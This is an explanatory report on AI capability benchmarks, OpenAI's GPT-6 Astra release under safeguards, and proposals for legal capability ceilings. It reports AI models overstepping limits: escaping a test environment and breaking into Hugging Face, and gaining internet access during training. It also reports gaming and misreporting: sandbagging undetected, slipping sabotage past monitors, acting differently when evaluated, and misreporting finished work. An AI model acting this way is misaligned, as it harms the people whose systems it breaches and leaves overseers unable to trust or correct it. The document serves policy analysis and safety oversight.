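AI has roughly caught up with the best human forecasters but has not clearly passed them. It has improved much faster in mathematics, programming and some kinds of puzzle. The leading models of 2025 and 2026 are general-purpose, so one model can write software, prove theorems and play games it has never seen. Chess and Go programs went straight past human level because their training rewarded winning rather than imitation. General-purpose models have similarly passed human level on several tests, although "human level" means something different on each.

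### Three measures

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of turn-based puzzle games that come without instructions. Players have to work out what the controls do and what counts as winning, then plan how to win. ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the test, sets its difficulty by trying the games on people, who need no specialist knowledge. People can solve all the games, though no one person has necessarily solved every game. The best model scored 0.5% when the test came out in March 2026. On 3 September, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, OpenAI's model scored 62.7% with the Standard harness, the software that connects different models to the games on equal terms.

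FrontierMath Tier 4 is a set of research-level mathematics problems from the research group Epoch AI. The human baseline is the specialists who wrote the problems rather than a panel of test-takers, and a specialist in one field might struggle with problems from another. The best model solved about 5% of the original 50 problems in July 2025. After finding errors in many FrontierMath problems, Epoch published a corrected set of 43 in June 2026, so later scores come from a slightly different test. QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026) reports that Astra scored 97.6% on the corrected set that September. Astra then solved the one problem that no AI had yet solved.

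METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, times skilled people on a range of tasks, mostly in software, and estimates the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. It calls this length the model's 50% time horizon. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gives GPT-4, released in March 2023, a horizon of 3.5 minutes. Claude Mythos Preview, which METR evaluated in March 2026, had a horizon of at least 16 hours, and METR warned in May that its tasks can't reliably measure anything longer. The horizon therefore doubled about eight times in three years, or once every four and a half months.

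| Measure | Who the humans are | Early result | Latest result | Time between |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-3, Standard harness | Test-takers without specialist knowledge | 0.5%, March 2026 | 62.7%, September 2026 | Under 6 months |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | Mathematicians who wrote the problems | About 5%, July 2025 | 97.6%, September 2026 | 14 months |
| METR's 50% time horizon | Skilled people, timed on each task | 3.5 minutes, March 2023 | At least 16 hours, March 2026 | 3 years |

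As with the game programs, nothing in these results suggests a barrier at human level. But they show less clearly than Elo ratings how far past that level a system has gone. Elo ratings have no maximum, so they could show chess engines overtaking people and then pulling away, whereas percentage scores stop at 100. METR's measure has no maximum either, but it is based on how long tasks take people, not how well people do them, so there is no number of hours at which a model becomes superhuman.

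The scores also depend on the software around a model, called its harness. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) says the company was puzzled when GPT-5.6 Sol, which had solved long-open problems in mathematics, did badly at the puzzle games. Its score tripled once the software kept the model's earlier reasoning and condensed long histories instead of losing them. Astra likewise scored 99.9% when ARC Prize used a different harness with similar features, though that result isn't comparable with the 0.5% in March. This dependence on software is a problem for any law that sets a ceiling by test score, because the same trained model could be below the ceiling in one set-up and above it in another, and users can change the set-up long after training ends.

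### The Riemann hypothesis

Mathematicians had worked since 1859 on the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about where a certain function of complex numbers equals zero. Those zeros determine how prime numbers are distributed. In October 2026 an AI proved a weaker statement, the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, and human experts have since worked through the argument, according to Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026). On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the full hypothesis that he had found with an internal version of the company's model Claude.

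The proof is about 17 million lines long, and nobody has read all of it. It is written in Lean, a programming language for writing mathematical arguments precisely enough for a computer to check. Such a proof can go wrong in two ways: a step may not follow from the ones before it, or the final theorem may not be the one its author claims.

A small program called a kernel checks the whole proof against a few logical axioms to rule out bad steps. Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, reported that all 175,187 parts of the proof passed, that it relied on only three standard axioms, and that separately written kernels also accepted it. Other tools compared the wording of the proved theorem with the statement of the hypothesis in Mathlib, Lean's library of mathematics, to check that it was the right theorem. International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted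 Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that the organisations behind Lean and Mathlib certified both the statement and the proof on 21 November.

The proof is therefore almost certainly correct, and reports that call it unverified are out of date. But mathematicians don't yet understand why it works. The Oxford mathematician James Maynard noted that nobody fully understands the proof yet, and he also found it "slightly unsatisfying" that it came from AI. In early December the Clay Mathematics Institute had not yet decided whether to award its $1 million prize for a proof made largely by AI.

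In *Riemann con leche*, Breitner (2026) recalls that AI models became very good at finding bugs in proof checkers during 2026, and that some people worried an AI might exploit a bug instead of proving what it was asked to prove. He had not seen an AI do this without being told to. Lean's developers responded by encouraging people to write more independent checkers, and there were 36 by December. Breitner wrote one that comes with a proof that it is correct. Because different people wrote the checkers in different ways, they are unlikely to share a mistake.

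People can evidently check work that they can't follow, at least in mathematics, where a kernel can apply exact rules without understanding the subject.

It is also hard to say who or what was superhuman. Alpöge chose the approach, and by his account Claude then went beyond his command of some of the mathematics. According to the Hindustan Times article *The Most Famous Problem in Math Was Just Solved by AI*, many mathematicians call such work "centaur science" because neither partner could have done it alone. That fits Narayanan and Kapoor's view that AI should be compared with people who have AI to help them. But Alpöge was one of the strongest young mathematicians in the world, and Claude still outpaced him. If the human share keeps shrinking, as it did in chess, AI will contribute most of the work in these partnerships.

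### Where the models fall short

METR's headline figures are for success half the time, and few employers would keep someone who failed at every second task. Reliability costs a great deal of length. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, had a 50% horizon of about an hour. Amadori, Behrens and colleagues (2025), in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI*, cite METR for 15-minute tasks in the same month, which appears to be its figure for 80% reliability. A simple curve fits both numbers. If h is the 50% horizon and t is the length of the task, the chance of success is

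P = h/(h + t).

A model with a one-hour horizon (h = 60 minutes) succeeds on 50% of one-hour tasks, 80% of 15-minute tasks and 95% of tasks that take about three minutes. If a model with a 16-hour horizon followed the same curve, it would succeed on 80% of four-hour tasks and 95% of tasks that take about 50 minutes. METR fits each model separately, so this is only a rule of thumb.

The fourfold gap between the 50% and 80% horizons looks like a delay rather than a limit on how reliable models can become. The UK AI Security Institute estimated in May 2026 that the 80% horizon doubles every 4.2 months. Closing a fourfold gap takes two doublings, so at that rate models reach 80% reliability on a task about eight months after they reach 50%.

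AI models also haven't mastered ordinary office work. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November 2026, and Journal du Net's *Fable 5.2 & Mythos 5.2* lists its results. It scored 89.3% on a test of operating a computer, but the test gave partial credit and the tasks didn't need the internet. On a test of automating business workflows, it scored 51.4%, and the top model, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, scored 53.9%.

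Small error rates can cause frequent failures in jobs with many steps. In a ten-step workflow where any error spoils the result, a model that gets each step right 90% of the time will succeed about 35% of the time (0.9^10). At 99% per step, it would succeed about 90% of the time. So a model that scores low on long tasks may be close to doing them well, although the last few errors may be hard to remove.

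Open-ended research has been harder for AI than proving theorems. In case studies by Kirgis and colleagues, published in July 2026, AI agents worked on the questions behind two unpublished machine learning papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers who wrote the papers rejected both results. Two papers are a tiny sample, and stronger models have come out since. The judges also knew unusually well what a good answer looked like, because they had already spent months on the same questions.

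In biology, a randomised trial found that models from mid-2025 gave novices no significant help with laboratory work. Carrying out a protocol takes practical skill as well as knowledge, and a written test of biology would not have measured that skill. Because the trial tested older models, its result is only weak evidence about the models of late 2026.

Deep learning pioneer Yann LeCun still considers current systems far from general intelligence. EconoTimes' *AI Leaders Debate Whether Humans Can Keep Control of Society's Future* (2026) reports that he cited self-driving, robotics, and routine tasks that children can do. Robotics is his best example, but it may not last. On a test with a simulated two-armed robot, Anthropic's Fable 5.2 scored 64.9%, against 27.6% for the version released ten weeks earlier, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver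 momentum ahead of IPO*. A simulation leaves out hazards that real robots face, such as wet floors and small children, so LeCun could be right about real robots for some time yet.

### What an uneven profile does to "human level"

People's abilities tend to go together, so someone who can do research mathematics can usually organise a dinner, or at least learn to. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* suggests that abilities may be less connected in AI models. The kind of intelligence behind the Riemann proof may not extend far beyond mathematics and programming, in which case AI could solve the hardest problems in mathematics and still struggle to plan a wedding.

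The blogger thezvi reports in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* that the business professor Ethan Mollick calls Fable 5.2 "almost" AGI or "jagged AGI". Such uneven ability makes it odd to speak of AI "reaching" human level. Suppose a system works four times as fast as the best human at mathematics and half as fast at planning events, and doubles its speed at both every year. A year later it matches the best human at planning events but is eight times as fast at mathematics, so a system that improves this way is never at human level in everything at once.

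A rule to stop at human level would therefore have to specify which skills count. A rule that applied once a system surpassed people at any skill would have banned chess engines, while one that applied only after a system surpassed them at every skill would permit an AI that was better than every mathematician and hacker but couldn't fold laundry. Averaging over many skills avoids both extremes, but the result then depends on how much weight each skill gets.

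The danger also depends on which skills come first. An AI that is superhuman at finding software flaws but poor at managing a budget could do a lot of harm before anyone would call it generally intelligent. An AI that is superhuman at designing AI might not need other strengths, because it could work on the skills it lacks.

### Fast and slow forecasts

That last possibility explains much of the disagreement about dates. The AI Futures Project, which expects self-improving AI within two to ten years, cares mainly about when AI can do AI research. In an April 2026 update, three of its forecasters estimated that METR's horizon doubles every 4 to 4.5 months. At that rate, a 16-hour horizon would reach about 160 hours, a working month, in just over a year.

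Amadori and colleagues collected other early dates. The former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner called AGI by 2027 "strikingly plausible", and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, thought a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" could exist as soon as 2026 or 2027. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio was 95% confident that superhuman intelligence would take between 5 and 20 years.

The Forecasting Research Institute's panel, surveyed in April and May 2026, gave much later dates. The median expert saw an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI existed. Assuming that happens, the median date was 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters. For the experts, that means roughly a 40% chance by 2050 (half of 80%).

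The institute's definition requires AI to do better than 90% of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. When AI's abilities are uneven, the institute's date depends on the last occupation in which AI meets that standard, while the AI Futures Project's date depends on one that AI masters early. Both could be right. AI might automate most AI research in 2028 but not outperform 90% of family therapists until the 2040s. The AI Futures Project would answer that automated research would soon close that gap, and the fast and slow views disagree mainly about whether it would.

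Experts have recently predicted slower progress than has occurred. The institute said in 2026 that its median expert seemed to be substantially underestimating progress. Understanding AI reports that the institute's superforecasters had given only a 10% chance that another Millennium problem, one of a group of famous problems that includes the Riemann hypothesis, would be solved by the end of the year. The mathematician Terence Tao had speculated in October about an AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis by 2050, and Alpöge published one the next month.

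These forecasting errors matter less than they seem to. Mathematics offers practice problems and automatic checks, so fast progress was most likely there. A forecaster who underestimated how quickly AI would prove theorems may still be right about robots, or about jobs where people can't agree on what good work is. Progress in AI also depends on money and electricity, and either could become harder to get.

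Amadori and colleagues describe two camps that both expect superintelligence soon but disagree about what to do. One camp thinks its builders will be able to control it, so the first country to build it will dominate the rest, and they want that country to be their own. The other thinks nobody will be able to control it, so nobody should build it.

### Is the path a choice?

On 22 November 2026, two days after the Riemann announcement, Meta's chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang, posted an essay that began by declaring superintelligence was arriving. TheWrap's *Meta AI Chief Warns Against Handing Over Society to Artificial Superintelligence* quotes his main claim, that the remaining gaps before models greatly surpass people in every field "are no longer intelligence". He thought models lacked specialised know-how, experiments and "plumbing", the technical work of connecting models to everything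 else.

In the same essay, Wang criticized the industry's habit of treating superintelligence as inevitable and asking only how to build it safely, which he called lazy. He found it hard to imagine people keeping control of unlimited self-improvement or a system a thousand times smarter than they are, and he wanted the whole industry to leave the "default path". The next day he added that "this path is not inevitable", as ETV Bharat's *Superintelligence Is Near, Warns Meta's Alexandr Wang* (2026) reports.

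Wang's claims that superintelligence is arriving and that it isn't inevitable are consistent if he means that it will arrive unless the industry changes course. But he didn't say what change he wanted. The Free Press Journal's *'Humanity Should Not Surrender Control To AI'* points out that he left open whether Meta was on the default path. Will Fithian, a statistician at Berkeley, objected that Wang never proposed that Meta slow down or that governments intervene. In a reply quoted by Common Dreams, Fithian said the obvious alternative was to stop training new frontier models and negotiate with China to make the halt international.

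Wang did mention some choices firms had made. Meta had delayed its Muse model for months over safety, and its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, had called on all laboratories to devote most of their computing power to serving customers rather than to self-improvement. Investors have a choice too, because frontier AI development stops if people stop funding it. Anthropic floated on the Nasdaq in the week of the Riemann proof, and EconoTimes notes that its filing used the term "closed loop" for successive generations of its models speeding up one another's development. People who bought the shares were helping to pay for that loop.

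Yet many of the people building superhuman AI feel unable to stop. *Being Against Handoverism*, by thezvi, quotes the writer Ruxandra Teslo as saying that some of them want an external force to stop them because they can't do it on their own. Competition could explain this. Suppose five laboratories are each a month apart. If the leader stops, the next one reaches the same point a month later, so the leader can truthfully say that stopping alone would change little. All five can say this, even though stopping together would change a lot. "It will happen anyway" can therefore be true for one firm acting alone without being true for an industry or a government.

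The inevitability argument is strongest on the separate question of whether anyone could enforce a joint halt, including on firms in other countries, because it no longer depends on anyone's laziness. But it is then a claim about enforcement, which people can test against particular proposals.

If Wang is right that models now lack know-how, connections and experiments more than intelligence, then they are limited largely by access, which people control. A hospital can decide whether a model sees its records, and a laboratory can decide whether it runs the equipment. Wang doesn't draw this conclusion, but institutional control would then be more useful in the near term than his warnings suggest. A limit on training would also be less effective against existing models, since they could keep gaining influence without becoming smarter.

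People disagree about whether society can keep using such systems without ending up governed by them. thezvi thinks every plan except not building superintelligence either involves handing over control or is at least as bad. Amodei, answering critics on 25 November, distinguished governing a society from limited jobs that AI could do independently, such as designing a cancer drug or building a piece of software from start to finish. He said that efficiency could not make AI's public decisions legitimate. His distinction is clear enough for cancer drugs but less clear for software, because Anthropic said in June that Claude was already responsible for more than 80% of the code the company accepted, and some of that code goes into building the next Claude.

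## GPT-6 Astra: a highly capable model released under institutional controls

On 3 September 2026, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, two days after concluding that the model could break into well-protected computer systems without human guidance. The company trained Astra to refuse dangerous requests, monitored what it did, and reserved advanced cybersecurity work for a small group of testers, but did not try to make the model less capable. OpenAI's controls on other models had failed that summer.

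### The July intrusion

Hugging Face runs a website where developers share AI models and data. Between 11 and 13 July, several models that OpenAI was testing for cybersecurity skills escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems and parts of OpenAI's own research network. OpenAI (2026) disclosed the incident on 21 July. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), most of the activity came from an internal research model about as large as GPT-5.6 Sol, Astra's predecessor. Two independent groups, METR and Redwood Research, investigated. METR counted about 1,200 agents (copies of the models working by themselves on long tasks) and found that about 700 had joined the attack.

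The models were running with reduced safeguards. Testers often have to remove safeguards to find out what a model can do, so a model can be most dangerous while it is being tested. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) says that Astra was not involved and that the safeguards on OpenAI's released products would have prevented the intrusion. Even if that is right, a law capping capability would not remove this danger, because regulators would also need to know what a model could do without its safeguards.

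The timely information that Wiener asked for helps only if someone acts on it. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed or failed to act on several signs that its models were getting out of their test environments. CyberScoop (2026) adds that OpenAI traced the behaviour back more than two months and called it a failure of alignment as much as of security.

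The day before it disclosed the intrusion, OpenAI described a case in which it did act. In *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), the company says it paused internal access to a model built for long tasks after seeing failures that its tests had not caught. It wrote new tests based on those failures, added monitoring and then restored limited access. Few people were using the model at the time, which presumably made the pause easier.

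### The threshold and the first pause

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* sets two capability levels that trigger safeguards, High and Critical. OpenAI may not release a model at the High level until safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk. At the Critical level, OpenAI also needs safeguards during development, even if it plans no release. Help Net Security's *GPT-6.1 Terra meets OpenAI's Critical cyber threshold* (2026) explains that the rules call for halting further development until OpenAI specifies safeguards that meet the Critical standard.

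In cybersecurity, a model is Critical if it meets either of two conditions:

- It can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected real-world systems, with no human help.
- It can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target when someone gives it only a general goal.

Neither condition is defined by human-level ability. Teams of skilled people can also attack well-protected targets, so a model could be Critical without being superhuman. The framework also sets no limit on capability, because a Critical model may be released once the safeguards are good enough. OpenAI's leaders make that decision, overseen by a committee of the board. An internal group advises them, but they may reject its advice.

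On 7 August, OpenAI said in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level. On 18 August it announced that it had paused reinforcement learning (the stage of training that rewards a model for good results) for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. It kept its largest planned run on hold until 28 August, when it had new security requirements in place. On 1 September it rated Astra Critical, making it the first model to reach that level.

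The framework therefore slowed OpenAI down on suspicion rather than proof. But OpenAI began selling Astra two days after the rating, having judged for itself that its new safeguards were sufficient.

### What the release restricted

OpenAI restricted what people could use Astra for more than who could use it. The general version refuses advanced cybersecurity work. A small group of testers got access to those capabilities first, and OpenAI planned to use a programme called Daybreak Blue to extend access to others doing defensive work. The model refuses a wider range of requests from accounts that look risky.

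In OpenAI's test of attempts to trick a model into giving forbidden cyber help, Astra refused 91.5% of the attempts and GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59%. If each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of success, an attacker who made eight would have a slightly better than even chance of succeeding at least once. Real attempts are not independent, since a model that refuses one trick will often refuse similar ones, but refusals alone would still not stop a persistent attacker. OpenAI also has other layers of defence, including software that looks for misuse across conversations.

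Additional software monitors Astra's reasoning and actions whenever it uses tools, and stops anything that looks unauthorised. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports OpenAI's warning that this would sometimes interrupt legitimate work, including work unrelated to cybersecurity. Such errors are hard to avoid when dangerous tasks are rare. Suppose one task in 100,000 is dangerous, and a monitor catches every dangerous task but wrongly flags one harmless task in 1,000. It will flag about 101 of every 100,000 tasks, and all but one of those will be harmless. Users and managers then have good reason to want a less sensitive monitor.

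The monitor relies partly on Astra's chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out while it works. OpenAI concedes in its *Safety overview* (2026) that Astra is harder to monitor than Sol. Astra has more control over what it writes in its chain of thought and is less likely to include incriminating information. When testers told it to do badly on purpose in an evaluation, it did so undetected, and it sometimes got sabotage past OpenAI's internal monitors.

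Those tests show what Astra can do when someone asks it to evade monitoring. OpenAI found that, without such a request, Astra behaves better than Sol. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra was flagged for serious misbehaviour about half as often as Sol. In tests modelled on the July incident, Sol tried to break into surrounding systems 56% of the time, while Astra never did.

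These are large improvements if the measurements are sound. But fewer flags could mean that Astra behaves better or that it hides bad behaviour better. It may also behave well partly because it recognises tests. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, thezvi describes it as highly aware of being evaluated, sometimes without saying so. OpenAI concludes that it needs ways of checking alignment that don't depend on the chain of thought.

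### A second failure and a cancelled release

On 20 September, a research model in training gained limited access to the internet, though OpenAI had spent August strengthening its isolation. The company stopped training and testing its most capable models for 11 days, according to *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a report by the Chinese technology site IT之家. OpenAI now trains frontier models without live internet access. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) says the July incident showed why isolation should not be the only defence.

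Before resuming on 1 October, OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to break out of the new system. The agents found previously unknown flaws, which OpenAI fixed. OpenAI also built a control that can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order, but someone or something still has to notice that the model needs stopping.

The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that a pilot review by METR and Redwood earlier in the year found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems. Agents could have used one of them to keep hundreds of actions from being monitored. OpenAI said it had fixed all the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood had not verified this. By late October, OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents.

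In late September OpenAI also cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which was not the model involved in the September incident. *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, by thezvi, quotes a Wall Street Journal interview with Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems. She said the model did not always tell users the truth about what it had done, and that it pushed ahead with tasks without asking permission.

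The cancellation set OpenAI back in a close race with Anthropic. But Sam Altman, its chief executive, called it a normal business decision because the model would not have been good for users. A company has commercial reasons to hold back an assistant that misreports its own work, so the cancellation is weak evidence of what OpenAI would do with a popular model that its safety staff considered dangerous.

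By 27 October OpenAI had released GPT-6.1 Terra, a cheaper model also rated Critical in cybersecurity, to all its Plus, Pro, Enterprise and Edu users. Terra kept Astra's protections, but less than two months after the first Critical rating, that rating no longer meant a cautious launch to a few users. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra followed on 17 November. According to its system card, the safety report that OpenAI publishes with a model, GPT-6.2 Astra behaved much like GPT-6 Astra in most alignment tests but was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting its work. It was also the first model OpenAI had released at its High level for AI self-improvement.

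The August and September pauses lasted about 25 days in total, less than a fifth of the time METR's time horizons have been taking to double. The pauses gave OpenAI time to repair particular faults but did little to slow the growth of capability. OpenAI nevertheless considered the September pause enough of a setback to cite it on 30 November, when it proposed industry-wide limits, according to Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026).

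### Safety cases

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September, argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally these would be safety cases, which engineers already write for aircraft and nuclear plants. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) defines a safety case as a documented argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a given context. A safety case consists of claims, evidence and arguments that connect them.

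A safety case can rest on the claim that a system cannot do a certain kind of harm. The evidence would be tests in which the system failed even though skilled testers did everything they could to help it succeed. A safety case can also rest on the claim that the system could do the harm but safeguards will prevent it. This requires evidence about the safeguards, including how they hold up if the system works against them.

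After 7 August OpenAI could no longer confidently claim that Astra was unable to carry out serious cyberattacks, so any case for releasing it had to rest on preventing them. A capability limit would in effect accept only the argument that a model is unable to do serious harm. This argument is simpler because it does not depend on a monitor working or on staff responding to an alarm. But if a model can deliberately do badly on a test without anyone noticing, as Astra did when told to, a low score does not prove inability. Regulators who enforced a limit by testing would have the same problem.

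According to IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*, OpenAI's guidelines would also have several senior managers review each case, and any of them could veto the run. The people in charge of a run would answer for its safety in their performance reviews. Training would stop automatically if nobody acknowledged a high-priority safety alert in time. That last rule addresses what went wrong before July, when warnings did not lead to action.

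But the reviewers would all still work for OpenAI, which says it is working towards full safety cases. Safety cases are also harder to write for AI. Lee and colleagues point out that engineers design an aircraft to a precise specification and can then largely leave its safety case alone until the design changes. Developers discover what an AI model can do only after training it, and its behaviour can change with the wording of a request or the software around it, so a safety case that was sound at launch may be out of date a month later.

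### Outside testers

METR and Redwood wrote a 91-page analysis of the July incident, but Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI asked them to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July. That excluded the spring, when the behaviour emerged and OpenAI could most easily have prevented the attack.

In November OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* says the assessors may receive source code, training data and unfinished models, depending on what each assessment needs. Apollo will have a team of six at OpenAI for four months to find out whether models could secretly work against their developers and whether OpenAI would notice.

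thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors but says that the arrangement falls short of Altman's pledge in September to match Anthropic, which had promised evaluators the access of an employee. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its reports, including evidence for its conclusions, though not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may say how the removals affect its conclusions.

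This is better than the position of Enron's board and auditor, because a reader at least learns that something is missing. But OpenAI chose the assessors and agreed the terms, and an assessor who finds a serious danger can only report it.

### Who can compel whom

Public authorities can, in principle, do more. Under the EU's AI Act, the European Commission has been able to enforce the rules for general-purpose models since August 2026. It can demand documents from a developer, evaluate a model itself, order the developer to reduce a risk, and restrict a model or remove it from the European market. It can also fine the developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

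The Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Crossing this threshold brings extra duties rather than a ban. It is much less clear how far the Commission's powers extend to a model that no customer in Europe has used. The July intrusion came mainly from such a model. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which sets out how the company complies with European and Californian law, covers the company's released models but only some risks from its internal ones.

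California requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, and the state's attorney general can seek penalties if they don't. This makes some of a company's promises legally binding, although the company still writes them. California has also sued OpenAI, and Attorney General Rob Bonta cites 80 incidents that he says show a loss of control and a culture that puts growth ahead of safety.

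An Illinois law lets the state require AI developers to undergo outside audits. An audit can stop a dangerous model only if someone has the power to act on a bad report and is willing to use that power against a large company.

President Trump and six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September. The companies promised internal controls and outside audits, but the accord is voluntary and has no legal force. It may still have had some effect, since OpenAI says that its November assessments support its commitments under the accord. OpenAI has itself asked for binding rules. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (Lehane, 2026), its chief global affairs officer called on Congress to set mandatory national safety requirements based on capability. A bill that cites the 2026 incidents would go further and ban superintelligence outright.

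### Would a human-level ceiling have prevented July?

A low enough ceiling on capability would have prevented the intrusion. If nobody had been allowed to train models more capable than those of early 2023, which could manage only tasks of a few minutes, no agent could have carried it out.

A ceiling at human level might not have prevented the intrusion. Groups of people break into company networks every year, so it did not require superhuman skill, even if no human group could have worked as fast. A law that limited AI to the ability of a typical person would have banned the models, along with a great deal of useful software, but one that set the limit at the ability of the best human hackers, or an organised team of them, might have allowed the models.

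The number of agents makes this worse. If each agent has a 0.5% chance of finding a way into a system and 700 agents try independently, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.995^700, or about 97%. The true figure would be lower because copies of the same model tend to make the same mistakes. But if the agents share what they learn, one success is enough for all of them, and a developer can start hundreds of copies of a model far more easily than anyone can hire hundreds of skilled hackers.

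Lawmakers could respond by measuring the capability of the whole group of copies. They would then need institutional controls on how many copies a company runs and whether those copies may communicate, because a ceiling on what a single model can do would not restrict either.

A preprint from October 2026 makes a related argument in general terms. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, describe a "capability-control gap" at time t as

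G(t) = C_AI(t) − C_control(t),

where C_AI is how much AI systems can do that matters and C_control is people's combined ability to understand, monitor, limit and interrupt them. If capability grows faster than control, the gap widens. Sienicki and Sienicki stress that neither quantity has an agreed unit, so nobody can calculate G, and that a widening gap does not prove that control is inadequate, since there may have been a large safety margin to begin with. They also argue that control can fail without AI surpassing people in every area, because more limited systems are hard to control when there are many of them or when they have access to important decisions. The July intrusion fits that description well.

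The formula is less helpful when it treats capability and control as separate quantities, because a change in one can change the other. Astra's greater control over its written reasoning made it more capable but also made OpenAI's monitoring less effective. In some tests, GPT-6.2 Astra was even better at evading that monitoring. Capability can also strengthen control, as it did when OpenAI's agents found flaws in the company's containment before training resumed. Outside assessors could begin to measure which effect is larger by giving each new model the same evasion tests against both the old monitors and the best new ones.

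## The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act and other proposals for a legal ceiling

Astra got some sabotage past OpenAI's monitors when testers asked it to, and later models may be even harder to monitor. People who want a legal ceiling on AI expect that monitors will eventually be unable to keep up. They argue that nobody can now show that a system far more capable than people would stay under control, and that nobody could undo the mistake if it did not. They conclude that governments should forbid such systems at least until someone can show that they are safe. Miotti (2026), in *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can*, wants governments to act before there is "another warning shot".

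Experience with weaker systems gives limited reassurance about more capable ones. An engineer can test a bridge by loading it with far more weight than it will ever carry. But observing a system that cannot escape its overseers shows little about what it would do if it could, so the first real test would come with the first system able to escape.

How long it is worth waiting can be put as a simple inequality. Let b be the benefit of having superintelligence for one year, L the loss if it escapes control, and d the amount by which another year of research would reduce the chance of that loss. Someone who means to build the system eventually should wait another year if

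d × L > b.

If the loss equals a thousand years of benefits, a year's delay is worthwhile as long as it cuts the risk by more than 0.1 percentage points. That is a low bar, but a pause in which nobody learns anything about control doesn't meet it. Such a pause gives up a year of benefits without reducing the risk, so it is worthwhile only if the risk is so high that nobody should build the system at all.

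In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Nick Bostrom discussed limiting an AI's capability, which he called "stunting". A developer could run an AI on slow hardware with little memory, or restrict the information it receives. Bostrom argued that a lightly stunted AI might work out how to make itself more intelligent, while a heavily stunted one would be just another piece of software. He added that a heavily stunted AI would be safe but would not prevent some other system from setting off an intelligence explosion, perhaps only slightly later.

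Twelve years later, the dilemma looks less severe. The models of 2026 are extremely useful and, so far, none has taken control of its own development, so there is evidently a lot of room between dumb software and an AI that takes over. The point about other systems is harder to answer. A developer who holds back alone doesn't stop others from going ahead, so supporters of a ceiling want a law that binds everyone.

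### Aguirre's three properties

In *Keep the Future Human*, Anthony Aguirre argues that the danger lies in AI systems that combine high levels of autonomy (acting without supervision), generality (working across many kinds of task) and intelligence (doing the tasks well). He does not want to limit intelligence by itself. He would allow a chess engine, which is intelligent but narrow, and a self-driving car, which is autonomous and fairly intelligent but only drives. He would also allow a general and intelligent chatbot that answers questions on any subject while a person decides what to do with the answers. He thinks such systems could deliver most of what people want from AI.

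The rules would get stricter as a system became stronger in the three properties. Regulators would ask little of a developer whose system was strong in only one, but they would have to approve a safety plan before anyone trained a system strong in all three. Developers of systems strong in all three would also face strict liability, meaning they would pay for harm even if they had been careful. Nobody could build a system that used more than a fixed amount of computation until countries agreed to raise the limit. Aguirre suggests limits of 10²⁷ operations for training a model and 10²⁰ operations per second for running one, which is about what 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips can do at full speed.

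This is a better target than "human level" because it does not restrict chess engines or protein models. Its weak point is autonomy, which users can add. Soon after GPT-4 came out in 2023, hobbyists wrote programs that fed its answers back to it as new instructions, turning a chatbot into a crude agent. A developer can sell a supervised general system in good faith, and customers can then remove the supervision. Aguirre's liability rule helps, since a developer who might have to pay for the resulting harm has a reason to make autonomy difficult to add. It helps much less if the developer has published the model for anyone to download, or if the harm is larger than any company could pay for.

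### The Statement on Superintelligence

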